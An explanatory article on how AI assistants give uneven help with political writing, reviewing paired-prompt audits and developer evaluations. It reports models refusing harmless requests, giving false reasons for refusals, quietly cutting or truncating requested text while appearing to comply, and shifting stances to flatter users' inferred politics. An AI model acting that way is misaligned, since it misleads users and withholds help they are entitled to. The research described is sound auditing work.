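# How an AI assistant's willingness to help shapes what users argue and believe

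## How helping can influence someone without arguing with them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and write emails, essays and speeches on almost any subject. Each runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained to predict the next word in vast collections of text. Hundreds of millions of people write with AI, according to *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). Some of what they write is political. An assistant may help more fully with one political request than with a comparable request for the other side, or from another person. This is called uneven compliance, and it could affect what people argue in public, and perhaps what they believe, even if the assistant never makes a case to them.

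Suppose a city is about to vote on rent control, a legal limit on what landlords may charge. Ruth supports the limit and Tom opposes it. Each asks the same assistant for an 800-word opinion article for the local paper. Ruth gets a finished draft with a headline, worked-out arguments and a closing appeal to the reader. Tom gets five bullet points, each with a qualification, and a paragraph on how complicated housing policy is. The sides could just as well be reversed.

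The assistant gave Tom partial help, a reply that seems to comply but is shorter, weaker and more hedged than what he asked for. This differs from a refusal, in which the assistant declines the task openly or in effect. Neither user has seen an argument against their own position, apart from an occasional qualification in Tom's outline.

### From one request to a city's opinion

Several things have to happen before the difference between the two replies affects anyone else. First, Ruth and Tom must write differently because of it. Ruth changes a sentence or two and sends the piece off. Tom can write the article himself, press the assistant for a proper draft, submit something thinner or give up, depending on how much he cares and how much time he has. What they write may then change what they think. The same thing has to happen to many people, mostly in the same direction, before it shows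 on the letters page or in the vote.

The influence can stop at any of these steps. If Tom is a practised writer who wanted only a starting point, the outline sets him back twenty minutes and has no further effect. If few people ask for help with political articles, even a strong effect on those who ask will be faint across the city. Still, one reason to expect some of the influence to add up is that a single assistant serving both sides across the whole city leans the same way each time, so its lapses don't cancel out. When people relied on human ghostwriters, one who was lukewarm about Tom's cause might be offset by another who was keen on it.

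Arguing and believing are separate outcomes, and much of the difficulty in this subject comes from confusing them. Tom may drop his article but still oppose rent control as firmly as before. The paper then prints one fewer piece on his side, and its readers get a slightly different picture of what the city thinks, although the assistant has changed nobody's mind directly. Conversely, Ruth may find arguments in her draft that had never occurred to her, work on them, and end up more convinced than she was, even if the editor rejects the piece. Psychologists call this self-persuasion, a change of attitude that comes from producing or elaborating an argument oneself.

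Researchers therefore need to measure the opinion a text expresses separately from the opinion its writer holds. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a writing assistant set up to favour one side of a public issue would sway its users. Independent judges labelled what participants wrote, and participants gave their own opinion in a separate survey. Röttger and colleagues had writers rate their agreement with a political proposition from 0 to 100 before they wrote anything. Other people, who did not know which paragraphs involved AI, then judged what opinion each paragraph seemed to express. A design like this can show when a text sounds more extreme than its author is.

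### Why a model helps with one request and hedges on another

Tom can get his outline without anyone at the company having written an instruction about rent control. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) traces an assistant's political behaviour to several training stages and to layers that the developer adds afterwards. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns a great deal about the world by learning to continue text, but it may respond to a question with another question. Instruction tuning corrects that with examples of requests paired with good responses. Next comes training on human preferences. The model generates several answers to the same prompt, people rank them, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. Developers then adjust the main model so that its answers score highly with the reward model.

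The people who rank responses have guidelines, but they still rely heavily on their own judgement. If they tend to rate a rousing article for rent control as good work and a rousing article against it as a little callous, the model can learn to treat the two sides differently without anyone having decided that it should. Only a test of the finished assistant can show whether this has happened on a given subject.

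Refusals come mostly from safety training, which developers designed for requests about things like weapons and fraud. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI traditionally taught its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Because intent shows mainly in wording, a model trained this way may answer a technical question in neutral language and refuse the same question when the phrasing sounds sinister. It may also refuse harmless requests, which researchers call false refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) traces part of the problem to the stock sentences that open refusals in training examples, which encourage a model to react to surface features of a request and pay less attention to its meaning.

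For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced the single boundary with a choice of three responses. The model can answer directly, give general guidance that stays within the safety rules, or decline with a reason and an alternative. In the reinforcement stage of training, each answer to a safety-related prompt gets a score for helpfulness, *h*, and a score for safety, *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

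*r* = *h* × *s*

An answer that clearly breaks the rules has *s* = 0 and gets no reward, however useful it is. A curt refusal may be perfectly safe and still get little reward, because *h* is low. When a full answer would score too low on safety, a general overview or a constructive alternative gets the most reward.

Tom's outline was roughly like that. Yuan and colleagues were concerned with explosives and computer intrusion, and an article about rents should fall well outside any such policy, so the resemblance isn't evidence that this training caused his trouble. But it does show why counting refusals is a poor way to look for uneven compliance. As developers move from flat refusals to graded help, more of the unevenness may be in replies that look cooperative.

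Other layers surround the model. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation. A classifier can block a request before it reaches the model, and a filter can change an answer before the user sees it. Developers also publish rules of conduct, most recently OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents such rules as a target and doesn't claim that the models already meet it perfectly. An outsider who sees only the reply usually can't tell which layer produced it.

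Developers have reasons to let the balance differ from topic to topic. According to Timoneda, every option has a drawback. Critics can quote a direct answer as the company's own position. An answer that agrees with whoever is asking avoids that, but it means giving different people different answers, which looks like manipulation once somebody compares them. Declining avoids both problems but makes the product less useful. The differences are hard to notice because they appear only when conversations are compared. Tom sees a cautious outline and has no way of knowing that Ruth got a finished draft.

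### Suggestions that nobody asked for

The chat assistants discussed so far reply when the user makes a request. Inline suggestions appear at the cursor while the person is still writing, usually in grey, and the writer accepts them with a keystroke or keeps typing. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of people writing about gratitude, offered both kinds of help in one editor. Participants could press a button for advice on their draft, and they also received automatic completions generated from the text before the cursor.

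Inline suggestions appear without a request, so the assistant has nothing to refuse, but it can still be uneven by suggesting one view more often than others. An assistant that does this, whether by design or as a by-product of training, is an opinionated assistant. If Tom types "Rent control would" and the assistant suggests "help families stay in their homes", he can ignore the suggestion, but he has already read it and now has to recall the sentence he had in mind. Rejecting bad suggestions only partly protects a writer. As *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out, people who accept only the ideas they agree with are still choosing from a set that the assistant has filtered.

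Both kinds of help are increasingly built into the programs where people already write. In November 2026, Google (2026) announced that it was extending its Gemini features in Gmail to more users of Workspace, its office suite. Alamo (2026) reports in *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays* that the drafting tool and the summaries of long threads are on by default, though each user can switch them off. Users can therefore be offered a draft of an email without first deciding to consult an AI.

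### Persuasion and agreement are different things

Most worry about AI and opinion concerns overt persuasion, in which someone instructs an assistant to argue for a position and change the user's mind. Persuasion can also be covert. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared a single openly persuasive conversation with weeks of using an assistant that slipped in arguments against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever it could. Both treatments involve an instruction, a target opinion and a message, which works only if the user receives it and then accepts it.

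Ruth and Tom receive no such message. Both raised the subject themselves and already had a view, and the assistant made one view easier to express than the other. Jakesch and colleagues coined the term "latent persuasion" for the influence a model has when it produces some opinions more often than others, possibly by accident. The user's own request creates the opportunity for this influence, but it reaches only people who want to write something, and their opinions may be the hardest to change.

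Accommodation is a different effect, in which the assistant moves its answer toward the views the user has revealed. The research literature often calls this sycophancy. It also has roots in preference training, because the people who rank answers tend to prefer ones that agree with them. An assistant that simply accommodated its users would have written Ruth a good article for rent control and Tom an equally good one against it. Tom's hedged outline suggests that something other than accommodation shaped the answer, or that the assistant accommodates only one side.

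Accommodation and help that consistently favours one side would also affect opinion in a city differently. Accommodation tends to confirm people in what they already think, so supporters and opponents both grow more certain while the average opinion may stay the same. Help that consistently favours one side pushes the average towards that side. An audit that reports only an assistant's average position can miss accommodation completely, because flattering answers to the left and to the right cancel out.

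Real replies can mix all of these. If Tom's outline had come with three paragraphs on the hardships of tenants, the assistant would have been both giving him less help and arguing with him. An experiment that found a change in his opinion could not show which one caused it.

### Putting a number on a change of mind

Researchers usually ask people to rate a statement on a five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5). One answer is a noisy measure, so they often combine several. Velez and colleagues asked participants whether the government should provide a basic income, whether they supported one of $1,500 a month, and whether everyone should be guaranteed enough income to live on.

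Opinions also change for reasons unrelated to the assistant, such as the news or the experience of answering a survey. An experiment therefore needs to randomly assign people either to the assistant being studied or to a comparison group that uses an ordinary assistant or none. The attitude shift is the difference between the groups' average answers. Dividing it by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely opinions in the sample spread around the average, gives an SD effect. Researchers can use SD effects to compare studies with different scales, such as a five-point scale and a hundred-point scale.

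In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher gives 1,000 people an assistant that writes full drafts for rent control but hedges on drafts against it, and gives another 1,000 people an assistant that treats both sides alike. Two months later, everyone rates the statement "The city should limit rents". The first group averages 3.10 and the second 3.00, with a standard deviation of 1.25. The difference is 0.10 points, or 0.10 ÷ 1.25 = 0.08 standard deviations.

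This is an intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of giving the assistant to everyone in the first group, including those who never asked it about housing. Suppose only 400 of the 1,000 did ask. If the uneven help could not have affected the other 600, the whole shift came from the 400, and the average effect of the help on them is 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25 points, or 0.20 SD. The researcher can't get this figure by comparing the 400 with the 600, because people who ask about housing probably differed from the rest to begin with.

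A sample of 2,000 people is small for an effect of this size. With these figures, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.11 points either way, so the result is compatible with no shift. Also asking people for their opinions beforehand narrows the margin, but they may then feel bound by their first answer.

An average shift of 0.10 also doesn't show whose views changed. Everyone might have shifted slightly, or 100 people might have moved up a full point while 900 didn't move. Support for rent control would have risen by ten percentage points if those 100 went from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree", but not at all if they went from "agree" to "strongly agree".

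## When one side of an argument gets more help than the other

The rent-control experiment assumed an assistant that helps one side more than the other. Researchers test whether a real assistant does this by sending it matching requests to argue opposite sides and comparing the replies.

### From refusal to a weaker draft

Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, tried to sort ChatGPT's replies into compliance and refusal but found that two categories weren't enough. Of the 1,706 replies they labelled by hand, 1,060 did what the prompt asked and 346 refused outright. In another 215, ChatGPT answered a related but more acceptable question. It contradicted an assumption in the prompt in 61, gave an answer but disowned it in 21, and lectured the user in 3. Reuter and Schulze counted all of these as refusals, so nearly half of their refusals (300 of 646) weren't outright. They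 deliberately chose many offensive prompts, so ordinary users would have seen such replies less often.

The assistant might decline to write Tom's article against rent control, or offer him a history of housing policy instead. If the article rests on the claim that rent limits discourage building, the assistant might tell him the claim is wrong and not write the article. It might write the article but open it with a paragraph about the many people who disagree. Or it might write a shorter, duller piece than it wrote for Ruth. This last case is the hardest to detect because the reply contains no apology, warning or correction to search for.

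When models do refuse, they often give a reason. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, collected these reasons in the summer of 2025. In repeated rounds, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on subjects such as abortion, policing and religion. Wikipedia's tone is neutral and its licence lets anyone copy it, so there was little in the request itself to object to. Refusals were rare: 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1, 1.2 percent for GPT-5 and about 2.6 percent for DeepSeek. The models' explanations fell into four groups:

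- The text was too long.
- It broke a content policy, for example by repeating ethnic stereotypes.
- It made claims about real people or recent events that the model could not verify.
- It carried a legal risk, such as defamation or breach of copyright.

The reasons given for these refusals are poor evidence of the actual cause. GPT-4.1 cited length in 69.8 percent of its refusals, including its refusal to repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet Dai and colleagues found more than 380 cases in which longer pages came back in full. The copyright objection made little sense for Wikipedia.

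GPT-5 also gave many replies that seemed to comply but didn't. Some offered a "neutral" summary instead of the text, or a version with passages cut out. In others, the model agreed to repeat the whole page, then stopped partway and asked whether to continue. Dai and colleagues call such replies deceptive because a user may not realise that anything is missing. The refusal rate excludes these replies, so its fall from 3.9 to 1.2 percent probably overstates how much more GPT-5 complied. The pattern fits OpenAI's training of GPT-5 to give graded answers instead of flat refusals.

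Copying out an encyclopedia page isn't arguing for a side, and the study had no opposing requests to compare these with. It therefore shows what forms unhelpfulness takes, but not whether one side gets less help than the other.

### How to test a pair

A paired test starts with a list of disputed questions. For each question, the tester writes two requests for the same thing, such as an 800-word article for a local paper, that differ only in the side to argue. Each request goes into a new conversation so that the first reply can't affect the second. Somebody then labels the replies, preferably without knowing which result the tester expects, and compares the two in each pair.

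Testers also need to send each request more than once, because a model that complies the first time may refuse later. GPT-4.1 never refused to repeat the Wikipedia page "Anti-abortion movements" in its regular rounds of testing, but when Dai and colleagues sent the same request another 100 times, it refused 75 times.

Suppose a tester writes 200 pairs of requests about housing. Side A wants more regulation and side B wants less. The results, which are invented, look like this:

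| What the assistant refused | Pairs | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Both requests | 12 | 24 |
| Only the request for side B | 16 | 16 |
| Only the request for side A | 4 | 4 |
| Neither request | 168 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 44 |

The assistant refused 44 of 400 requests, an overall refusal rate of 11 percent. It refused exactly one request in 20 of the 200 pairs, a one-sided refusal rate of 10 percent. It refused side B in 28 pairs (14 percent) and side A in 16 (8 percent), a net lean of 6 percentage points against B.

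The overall refusal rate doesn't show that lean. An assistant that refused both requests in 22 pairs and complied with everything else would also have refused 44 of 400 requests, or 11 percent, while treating both sides the same in every pair. An assistant with the opposite lean, which refused side A alone 16 times and side B alone 4 times, would have the same overall rate.

The net lean also doesn't show how often the assistant helped only one side. If the 20 one-sided refusals had split ten and ten, the lean would be zero, but in one pair out of ten somebody would still have got help that their opponent did not. That matters to the people concerned, but less for opinion across a city, because the losses on the two sides roughly cancel out.

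If each one-sided refusal were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur about 1.2 percent of the time. The 95 percent margin of error on the lean is about 4.3 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from just under 2 points to just over 10. Both calculations assume that the pairs are independent. A tester who counts ten rewordings of one request about rent control as ten separate pieces of evidence will be too confident in the result.

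Tom's case would be among the 168 pairs with no refusal. To find it, the tester has to compare the replies' length, the number and depth of their arguments, their caveats and how well they are written.

### Swapping the countries

Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, ran a large test of this kind on international conflicts. They wrote 61 scenarios in which one country breaks international law at another's expense, then swapped the countries. In one scenario, set in 2028, Russian forces bomb an apartment building in a place called Eastville and kill 106 Ukrainian civilians. In the swapped version, Ukrainian forces kill 106 Russian civilians, and every other word is the same. Each prompt asked the model to classify the act under the law, rate its severity, defend the attacker or argue for the target.

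Sixteen of the country pairs were in political tension or active conflict. For comparison, the researchers also used eight pairs without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany, and eight pairs of invented countries. They gave 800 pairs of prompts to each of seven open-weight models (models anyone can download and run). The table covers the 600 prompt pairs per model that involved tension or conflict.

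| Model | Full refusals, share of replies | One-sided full refusals, share of pairs | One-sided rejections of the premise, share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 22.2% | 18.0% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10.6% | 12.2% | 14.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.1% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

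Qwen3.5-122B and GPT-OSS-120B refused almost equally often, in 22.2 and 21.1 percent of replies. But Qwen refused only one version of the story in 18.0 percent of pairs, compared with 3.8 percent for GPT-OSS. These real models show the same pattern as the invented housing example. GPT-OSS-120B looks even-handed partly because it so often refuses both sides, which leaves users on either side without help.

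One-sided rates don't show which side benefits, so Abboud and colleagues also worked out which country was treated better overall in each pair. For Russia and Ukraine, 176 pairs favoured Ukraine, 28 favoured Russia and 48 favoured neither. For Israel and Iran, 171 pairs favoured Israel and 22 favoured Iran. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged these comparisons, and any bias it has about the countries may have affected the results. In a small sample, 87 percent of the pairs with a clear direction favoured Israel over Iran when the judge was shown the countries' names, compared with 64 percent when the names were hidden.

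### How much of a difference is noise

The judge scored each pair of replies for inconsistency from 0 to 3 on five dimensions, for a maximum total of 15: loaded wording, the seriousness of the harm, the depth of the arguments, the legal standards and the assignment of blame. All seven models treated countries in tension or conflict less evenly than the comparison countries. The gap ranged from 0.5 points for Gemma to 2.1 for Qwen3.5-122B.

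Abboud and colleagues then measured how much of the score came from ordinary variation between replies. They reworded the opening line of some prompts, kept the countries in place, and had the judge compare the new reply with the old one. The average score was 2.54, compared with 3.78 when they swapped the countries in the same scenarios, so ordinary variation accounted for about two-thirds of the apparent unevenness.

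The problem was worst for depth of argument, where rewording the first line produced a score of 0.94 and swapping the countries produced 1.10. The difference was much clearer for loaded wording, where the scores were 0.30 and 0.62. If Ruth's draft had five arguments and Tom's had three, they would learn very little from that alone and would need a dozen drafts each.

Two of the four tasks, defending the attacker and arguing for the target, come close to comparing essays written for opposing sides. The least consistent task varied by model. Both Qwen models were least consistent when arguing for the target, with scores of 6.4 and 4.7, while Mistral was least consistent when defending the attacker. The Qwen scores partly reflect refusals and rejected premises, so they don't measure the quality of finished essays.

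A language model is also an imperfect grader. On a random selection of replies, two human raters agreed with each other at 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and Claude agreed with them at 0.69. Claude agreed with them far less on pairs chosen because two AI judges had disagreed about them. None of the raters was asked which essay would persuade a reader. For Ruth and Tom, the natural test would be to give matched articles to readers on both sides of the issue and ask how good each one is as advocacy.

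### The developers' own scores

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a paired-prompt evaluation in November 2025. eWeek's *Anthropic*, an explainer on the test, gives the example of two requests, one to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, strengthens healthcare and one to argue that it weakens it. The evaluation measures whether the two replies are equally detailed and engaged, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refuses. A model would do badly on the first measure if, much as happened to Tom, it wrote three solid paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

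According to Fortune (2025), the even-handedness ratings were 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for xAI's Grok 4, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic, which makes Claude, designed the test. It had already rewritten Claude's system prompt to ask for neutral terminology and for descriptions of opposing views that their holders would accept, which is much the same goal that the test measured. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that the company acknowledged there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it.

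An assistant that adds counterarguments to everything will score well on the measure of opposing views. But if Ruth's article has no counterarguments and Tom's has four, the average of two describes neither article, and Tom's is the weaker piece of advocacy. A tester therefore has to compare the number of counterarguments within each pair, as with refusals.

Earlier in 2025, Meta had reported that Llama 4 refused to respond on debated political and social topics less than 2 percent of the time, down from 7 percent for Llama 3.3. It also reported unequal refusals in less than 1 percent of responses, according to interest.co.nz, a New Zealand news site. Yet Llama 4 scored 66 percent on Anthropic's test, the lowest of the five models. The two companies used different prompts, and each had an interest in the outcome, so the figures don't have to contradict each other. Together they suggest that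 Llama 4 rarely refuses only one side but often gives one side better help.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes another approach, which uses about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has questions in five slants: charged liberal, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative and charged conservative. The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal one is about why the country funds "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one includes the claim that the country "is being invaded".

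The grader, itself the "thinking" version of GPT-5, checks responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without a valid reason. Scores run from 0, which would be perfectly objective, to 1. The older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Refusals were rare. Personal opinions, one-sided coverage and charged language that echoed the user's were more common.

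This test doesn't fully measure uneven help, because it penalises one-sided coverage only when the user hasn't asked for a single side, and Ruth and Tom both asked for one. The five versions of a question also aren't true pairs, since they differ in tone and in what they assert as well as in political direction. OpenAI found that strongly charged liberal prompts pulled its models further from objectivity than strongly charged conservative ones did. That could be because of the prompts' politics or just because the liberal ones happened to be more inflammatory.

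OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses in real use show any sign of political bias. Most of those responses have nothing to do with politics. If, hypothetically, 1 percent of responses were political, up to 1 percent of those could show bias.

These scores are for models from 2025. Developers also report tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. One of Anthropic's 2026 system cards has a section on political bias and even-handedness. The developer chooses the prompts and the grader for these tests.

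### Which side loses

In public debate, people often assume that AI models favour the left, and one audit gives that view some support. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024) used 2,200 prompts to ask 13 models for material for a fake campaign in Britain. Some prompts concerned voting, such as a false claim that polling day had moved, and others concerned made-up accusations against 50 members of Parliament. Many prompts differed only in whether they requested a social media account or post in the voice of a "left-wing" or "right-wing" person.

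Most models complied. Only three, Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro, refused more than a tenth of the prompts in any part of the test, and all three refused the right-wing voice more often than the left-wing one. They were also more likely to refuse a made-up story about a Labour politician than one about a Conservative, so both political differences disadvantaged the right. They refused stories about women more often than stories about men.

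Those three models are now several generations old, and even at the time the pattern didn't extend to the ten models that seldom refused. Williams and colleagues also had a category called "soft-refuse", for replies that don't decline the request but are more neutral than requested or oppose the requested sentiment. Across all the models, these were more common than open refusals, but most came from the five oldest, which may have failed to follow the instructions because they lacked the ability rather than because they were unwilling.

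Other tests have found uneven help that has little to do with left and right. In 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked ten widely used models to write material critical of governments and leaders. *An Export We Don't Want*, by board member Suzor, reports that the models were more than twice as likely to refuse when the target was Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand or Turkey, which restrict such criticism, as when it was Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom or the United States. Someone in London may therefore get less help with a satirical poem about the Thai government than with one about the British government. The board's report, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, adds that users may be unaware of such differences because they are hard to detect. The board could not determine the cause, a point that the American Enterprise Institute,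 a Washington think tank, stressed in its commentary.

A single score for an assistant's "political bias" is of limited use because the same model can lean one way when it writes in a partisan voice and another way, or not at all, when it criticises a government.

### When the requests deserve different answers

Helping one side more than the other is not always unfair. Few people would want an assistant to write a confident article claiming that vaccines cause autism just because it had written one claiming that they don't. After Meta rebalanced Llama 4, the LGBTQ+ organisation GLAAD complained that the model had begun to bring up conversion therapy, a discredited practice meant to change people's sexual orientation. In AI Magazine (2025), a GLAAD spokesperson objected to "both-sidesism" that equates junk science with established research. Some requests could also do more harm than others.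 Jesse Dodge of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), called refusals an important part of building a usable model and wondered why Meta would advertise having fewer.

The objection is sound, so a gap between two replies doesn't prove favouritism. A better test changes one thing at a time, as the election audit did with its partisan voices. A post spreading a false polling date is equally false and harmful whether its supposed author is left-wing or right-wing, so neither facts nor harm can justify refusing one version more often.

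Swapping names is less clean because it can change how believable a story is. Abboud and colleagues think this explains much of the unevenness they found. A model that has learned how two countries behave may treat one version of a scenario as plausible and the reverse as absurd. One user then gets the legal analysis, and the other is told that the events never happened or that one of the parties isn't a state.

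They checked this by telling the models to assume all the stated facts were accurate. The inconsistency score fell by 1.08 points for Qwen3.5-122B, 0.58 for Qwen3.5-397B and 0.43 for MiniMax, and barely changed for the other four. They then moved the scenarios from the future to 2023, a year the training data covered, to make the clash with known events more obvious. The score rose by 1.19 for Qwen3.5-397B and 0.68 for MiniMax. Across all the models and both changes, the score closely followed the share of pairs in which the model rejected only one version (a correlation of 0.90). Qwen3.5-122B was an exception, because with the earlier date its one-sided rejections rose from 22.3 to 27.8 percent of pairs but its score didn't change significantly.

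So some of the apparent side-taking was probably a clumsy attempt at accuracy. As Abboud and colleagues point out, the user with the implausible version still doesn't get the analysis. But the remedy is to train models to reason about a hypothetical case on its own terms, rather than to correct a preference for one country.

For harm, a tester can take out the harmful part and see whether the refusal remains. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, did this with 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. They extracted the topics of each prompt and asked the model only whether it could answer questions about them. Since that question is harmless, they counted a refusal of it as censorship. With *R*ᵣ as the refusal rate on the original prompts and *R*c as the rate on the harmless versions, they defined

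*S* = 1 − *R*c / *R*ᵣ

A model that refused 20 percent of the originals and 5 percent of the harmless versions would have *S* = 0.75, because removing the contentious wording cut its refusal rate by three-quarters. Yadav and colleagues concluded that most of the seven models they tested censor to some extent. The method can detect a model that avoids a subject entirely. It is much less likely to detect one that discusses rent control but refuses to write Tom's article, since a model can answer questions without committing to a position.

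Because the two sides may differ in factual support, a test needs to vary the side and the evidence separately. The tester could write four versions of a request for an article on rent control, arguing for or against it with either an accurate statistic or a false one. Suppose the assistant leaves the accurate statistics alone and corrects the false one in 90 percent of articles against rent control but only 50 percent of articles for it. Concern for accuracy can explain why it makes corrections, but not why it makes more of them in articles against rent control. If the rate were 90 percent on both sides, the assistant would be applying the same standard to everybody, even if opponents saw more corrections because their everyday requests contained more false statistics. The test depends on statistics that supporters and opponents both accept as true or false, which may be hard to find for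 rent control.

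## When help depends on who is asking

The paired tests described so far send each request in a new conversation, so the assistant knows only what the request reveals about the sender. Real users tell it more. Suppose Ruth has spent ten minutes telling an assistant about her rent increases, and Tom has spent ten minutes telling it that price controls always fail. Both then ask, "Should the city limit rents?" An assistant that treats anonymous requests from both sides alike could still give Ruth a direct answer and Tom a survey of the arguments, or agree with both of them.

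Neither would notice, because each sees only one conversation. The model receives the whole conversation at every turn, so Tom's earlier remarks can change its reply without any sign of this in the text. According to Timoneda, the most explicit public rules in mid-2026, from OpenAI and Anthropic, didn't cover how an assistant should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

A user's wording can change which side a model supports, even when the user doesn't state their politics. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models the same policy questions in two vocabularies, for example with "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. Changing only the wording switched the side a model supported in 16.9 percent of matched pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2 percent for the three closed ones.

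### Scripted users with randomly assigned politics

Researchers who study discrimination sometimes send employers matching job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Timoneda adapted this method to six AI systems and registered the plan before collecting data. The experiment used 7,500 conversations, 50 for each combination of system, topic and user. On abortion, Catalan independence and climate change, the scripted user held one of five positions, from strongly on one side to strongly on the other. Nazism and a deliberately trivial topic, pineapple on pizza, had fewer positions. Every topic also had a version in which the user revealed nothing.

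In the abortion conversations, the user sent seven scripted messages that mentioned a coming election, stated a view with growing force, summed it up and said thanks. The user then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and, whatever the system replied, pressed twice for a direct answer. The system was then asked to guess the user's politics on a scale from 0 (conservative) to 10 (liberal). Some systems often declined, but when they did guess, their guesses followed the assigned identity. Grok 4.3 placed strongly conservative users at 0.06 on average and strongly liberal ones at 9.78.

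Timoneda separates three things a system can vary. Engagement (*e*) is whether it takes a position at all. Stance (*s*) is the position it takes. Transmission (*τ*) is what its replies convey without an explicit position, for instance through the framing of a refusal or the answer to a related question later on. The system's policy, which Timoneda calls its speech regime, is then

*π*(*e*, *s*, *τ* | *u*, *t*)

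where *u* is the user's inferred political identity and *t* is the topic. If the user makes no difference, *u* drops out.

Assistants' behaviour falls into five types, based on engagement and stance. An *engager* answers most users and adjusts its position to each of them. A *fixed-position* system also answers most users but gives them all the same position. An *abstainer* rarely takes a position with any user. A *conditional engager* also refuses most of the time, but when it takes a position, it adjusts to the user. A *selective abstainer* answers some kinds of user and refuses others.

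Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, labelled each answer and scored its position from 0 to 10. They counted a balanced summary of both sides as a refusal unless the system presented the balance as its own view, so "refusal" here covers more than declining a task. The two judges agreed on 93.9 percent of labels, and Timoneda left out the rest. Both judges were also among the systems tested, but the main results hold with either judge alone.

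The check against a human was narrower, covering 700 answers from a pilot with an earlier GPT model that Timoneda scored by hand. The judges' scores correlated with Timoneda's at 0.74. Of the 555 pilot answers that the judges labelled as refusals or disagreed about, Timoneda had scored 208 slightly on the liberal side of the midpoint, so a reply can decline to take a side and still lean a little.

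### Who got an answer about abortion

On the abortion scale, 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases.

| System | Type | Refusals, all users | Took a position with strong conservatives / strong liberals | Average position given to strong conservatives / strong liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Engager | 7% | 76% / 90% | 4.8 / 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Selective abstainer | 92% | 35% / 5% | Too few answers to compare |
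| Grok 4.3 | Conditional engager | 85% | 14% / 24% | 0.1 / 4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Conditional engager | 76% | 16% / 26% | 0.1 / 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Conditional engager | 78% | 9% / 31% | 6.7 / 8.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Abstainer | 100% | 0% / 0% | None |

GPT-5.5's answers to strong liberals supported legal abortion in nearly all cases, while its answers to strong conservatives were closer to a compromise. When a user had revealed nothing, its answers averaged 6.8, which is on the liberal side, so they shifted towards both groups. Grok accommodated only conservatives. Its answers to strong conservatives nearly always favoured a total ban when they took a position, and its answers to strong liberals were slightly on the restrictive side of the middle.

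Claude took a position in 48 of 139 answers (35 percent) to strongly conservative users and refused 97 percent of the time with everyone else. The 35 percent is a share of answers rather than people, since each conversation produced up to three answers. Claude refused strong liberals 95 percent of the time, so if one strong conservative and one strong liberal compared a single reply each, only about a third of such pairs (0.35 × 0.95) would show Claude answering the conservative and refusing the liberal. Even users who suspected a difference would need to compare many conversations to confirm it.

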